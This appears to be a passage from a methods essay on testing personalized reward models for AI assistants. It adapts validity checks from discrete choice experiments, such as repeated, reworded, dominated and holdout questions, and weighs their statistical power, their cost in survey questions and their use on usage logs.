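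*Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied DIRECT to 27 studies that used choice experiments about AI. The studies reported 84% of the items on average, but only 52% reported on randomization and 37% on the effects that the design could estimate.

A study can score highly without testing its measurements. Authors who ran no validity tests and removed no participants can satisfy all 26 items by reporting that they removed nobody. Ride and colleagues warn against using their checklist as a score, partly because the items may not be equally important. Older quality scores have the same weakness. *The application of discrete choice experiments eliciting young peoples' preferences for healthcare* rated none of its 18 studies as low quality, although 89% of them did not explicitly report whether people's choices were valid. Developers of reward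 models therefore need a list of tests to run as well as a reporting checklist.

### Four criteria for a standard test

A standard test should detect a failure that accuracy alone does not reveal, work on free text, and require few questions. Its result should also change what the developer does next.

| Test | Failure that accuracy hides | Works on free text | Questions per user | What the result can change |
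|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | Users' own answers vary | Yes | 1 or 2 | How much improvement to expect from a better model |
| Repeat in swapped order | Users favor a position | Yes | 1, which can replace an ordinary repeat | How to present the options |
| Dominated option | Some users do not read | Only with an obvious fault | 1 | The length and difficulty of the survey |
| Transitivity | Preferences go in circles | Yes | 3 | Very little |
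| D-error | The questions cannot separate two attributes | After coding the texts | None | Which questions to ask |
| Non-attendance model | Users ignore an attribute | After coding, if attributes have names | None | Which attributes to examine in an experiment |
| Random holdouts, with log-loss | The model is overconfident | Yes | About 4 | Whether to rescale the model or use the pooled one |
| Randomized interviewer | The interview changed the preference | Yes | None, if the holdouts are the same for everyone | How the interviewer words its questions |

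Transitivity is the least effective test because Ana fails it almost as often as someone choosing at random. A developer would need about 400 users like her, each answering three questions, to have an 80% chance of showing that they were not guessing. A test with one dominated option, meaning one that is worse on both length and style, would need about 15 users.

Non-attendance models require no extra questions, but they need many users and cannot show why a weight is close to zero. They are therefore more useful for choosing what to investigate than for drawing final conclusions. The D-error is easier to justify as a routine check because it can be calculated without any answers.

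### Twenty questions

Suppose a developer can ask each user 20 questions and uses 12 of them to fit the model. Another four are holdouts, pairs drawn at random from the kinds of responses the assistant has to choose between. The developer later repeats two of these, one in the same order and one with the order swapped. One question is a reworded pair, with new texts that have the same attributes as one of the holdouts. The last is a dominated pair, in which one response breaks off mid-sentence.

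The next table shows what the developer might find with 200 users. The 95% margins of error assume that all answers are independent. The holdout margins would be slightly wider if the model predicted some users better than others.

| Test questions | Per user | Possible result | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random holdouts | 4 | The model predicts 70% correctly | 3.2 points |
| Repeat, same order | 1 | 79% give the same answer | 5.6 points |
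| Repeat, swapped order | 1 | 75% choose the same text | 6.0 points |
| Reworded pair | 1 | 68% make the equivalent choice | 6.5 points |
| Dominated pair | 1 | 5% choose the faulty response | 3.0 points |

As in the insomnia study, 79% agreement implies that the best possible hit rate is between 79% and 88%. With only 200 users, sampling error widens that range to about 73% to 92%. The model's hit rate of 70% therefore leaves room for improvement, but how much is very uncertain.

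If 68% of users make the equivalent choice on the reworded pair, the best hit rate for a model that sees only the coded attributes is roughly 68% to 80%. The model may already be close to this limit. If so, more questions about the same attributes would help little, and the developer should look for missing attributes instead. The 11-point difference between the exact repeat and the reworded pair would arise by chance only about 1% of the time, but the four-point difference between the two orders could easily be chance.

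If 5% of users choose the faulty response, about 10% were guessing, plus or minus six percentage points. That might be a reason to shorten the survey, but it doesn't show which users were guessing.

Two hundred users are too few to compare models that perform almost equally well. Suppose a personalized model and a pooled model disagree on 20% of the holdout choices. The developer would need about 8,000 holdout choices to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 1.4 points, which is what VRF achieved on PRISM. At four choices per user, that is 2,000 users.

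Four holdouts show almost nothing about one person. A model that is right 70% of the time gets at least three of the four right for 65% of users, but random guessing does so for 31%. Guessing would also produce a perfect score for about 12 of the 200 users. Two repeats don't show much either, because someone choosing at random has a 25% chance of matching their earlier answers on both. These tests can therefore be used to evaluate the questionnaire and the sample, but not to establish that Ana's reward model is right. A developer who shows her a personal accuracy score based on four choices would mislead her.

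### What the tests cost

The most obvious drawback is that the tests use eight questions that the developer could have used to fit the model. Fitting it to 12 answers instead of 20 makes standard errors about 29% larger. For David, with the combined design, they rise from 0.52 to 0.68.

The effect on predictions may be smaller. In the population where 80% of users like short responses and 20% like long ones, a model given those two groups correctly predicts 76.0% of short-or-long choices after 12 answers and 76.7% after 20. The loss from using 12 answers instead of 20 would probably be larger with ten attributes, because the model here has only one thing to learn about each user.

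Much of this loss is also temporary. Once the tests are finished, the developer can refit the model to all the answers except the one about the dominated pair. People make fewer mistakes on such easy questions than the logit model predicts, so including that answer would make their preferences look too strong. The other seven answers still add information, though somewhat less than answers to seven questions chosen for their efficiency. The reported hit rate is for the model fitted to 12 answers, and the final model should do slightly better.

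Fatigue is a more serious problem. Szinay and colleagues cite a limit of 18 tasks, and only 15% of the studies in Soekhai and colleagues' review used more than 16. *Exploring Relative Preferences for HIV Service Features Using Discrete Choice Experiments* singles out one study whose 20 questions may have caused fatigue. Choice tasks about medicine are usually short tables, but users of an AI assistant have to read complete responses. If each pair has one response of 60 words and one of 160, 20 pairs contain 4,400 words, which take about 18 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. The interviews in the GATE and OPEN experiments lasted five minutes.

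Medical researchers usually include fewer test questions. Gisbert, Schreiber and colleagues (2024), in *Benefit-Risk Trade-offs and Patient Preferences for Therapy Selection in Ulcerative Colitis*, gave each of 631 patients ten designed tasks, plus a practice question, a repeated question and a question with a dominated option. This design is reasonable for estimating average preferences, but it has no holdout questions, which a developer needs to test predictions about individuals.

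Another way to save questions is to measure how well the fitted model explains each person's existing answers. Market researchers use the root likelihood, which is $e^{-\text{log-loss}}$ for that person's choices and equals 0.5 for a model that gives each option in a pair a 50% probability. *The Sensitivity and Specificity of Repeated and Dominant Choice Tasks* compared this measure with repeats and dominated options in four new surveys. The root likelihood was considerably better at detecting incorrect patterns of answers in all but one scenario.

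That is a good argument against using repeats and dominated options to screen individuals. But the root likelihood cannot replace them for other purposes. Ben barely cares how the assistant writes, so his root likelihood would be close to 0.5 even if he read every word. Carla's would be low if she always chose the response with sources but the model had no attribute for sources. A repeat could still show that her choices were stable.

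The best way to reduce the burden is to test only some users. A developer with 2,000 users can choose 200 at random for the full 20 questions and ask the others only the 12 for fitting. The average user then answers 12.8 questions, and the margins in the table stay the same. The choice has to be random because volunteers would probably be more patient than other users. The results also need to include people who give up before question 20, at least as a dropout rate. A small group may need extra testing. If 5% of users read the assistant's answers in a second language, a random 200 would include only about ten of them.

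### Systems that never run a survey

Many assistants learn from ordinary use, and developers can run some of the tests on logs of that use without adding a 20-question test to the product. For example, a developer can fit the model to a user's reactions from January to March, predict the user's April reactions, and compare the model's log-loss with that of a pooled model. The developer can also code the assistant's logged responses and calculate how much information the user's reactions contain about each attribute.

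Both calculations have a weakness, because the log contains only responses the assistant chose to give. Suppose the assistant has learned that Ana likes short responses and gives her one 95% of the time. Her reactions carry only about a fifth as much information about her length preference as they would if half the responses were long. The model might predict her reactions well for months while nobody finds out whether she has started to prefer longer responses. Varying the length at random in a small share of responses would fix this.

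Randomization allows other tests without extra questions. If the product sometimes shows two responses side by side, the developer can randomize their order and check how often users choose the one on the left. If it asks clarifying questions, the developer can randomly vary their wording and compare what users do afterwards. An existing log can be used for either test only if it records what the user saw and in which position.

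Tests that use repeats, reworded pairs or dominated options need questions written for the purpose. Ghafouri and colleagues list the data that each consistency test requires, including the same items in different sessions and equivalent items in different words. Ordinary use rarely produces such data. When Ana asks the assistant the same thing twice, it may be because she was unhappy with the first answer, so the assistant will probably give her a different one.

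Logs of ratings also don't show differences in what people mean. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which may mean informative to one person and emotionally supportive to another. Both could rate consistently, so even having them rate the same responses again would not reveal the difference. The developer would have to ask them about several specific qualities, or have them choose between an informative response and a supportive one.

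A product that already shows occasional side-by-side comparisons can run these tests without a separate survey. It can include a holdout in one session and repeat it in a later one, so that no user faces 20 questions at once. A faulty response does little harm in these comparisons because the user can take the other one. The developer can also randomize the time between repeats. If agreement is 79% after a day and 65% after two months, users' tastes have probably changed, and the model should give their older choices less weight.
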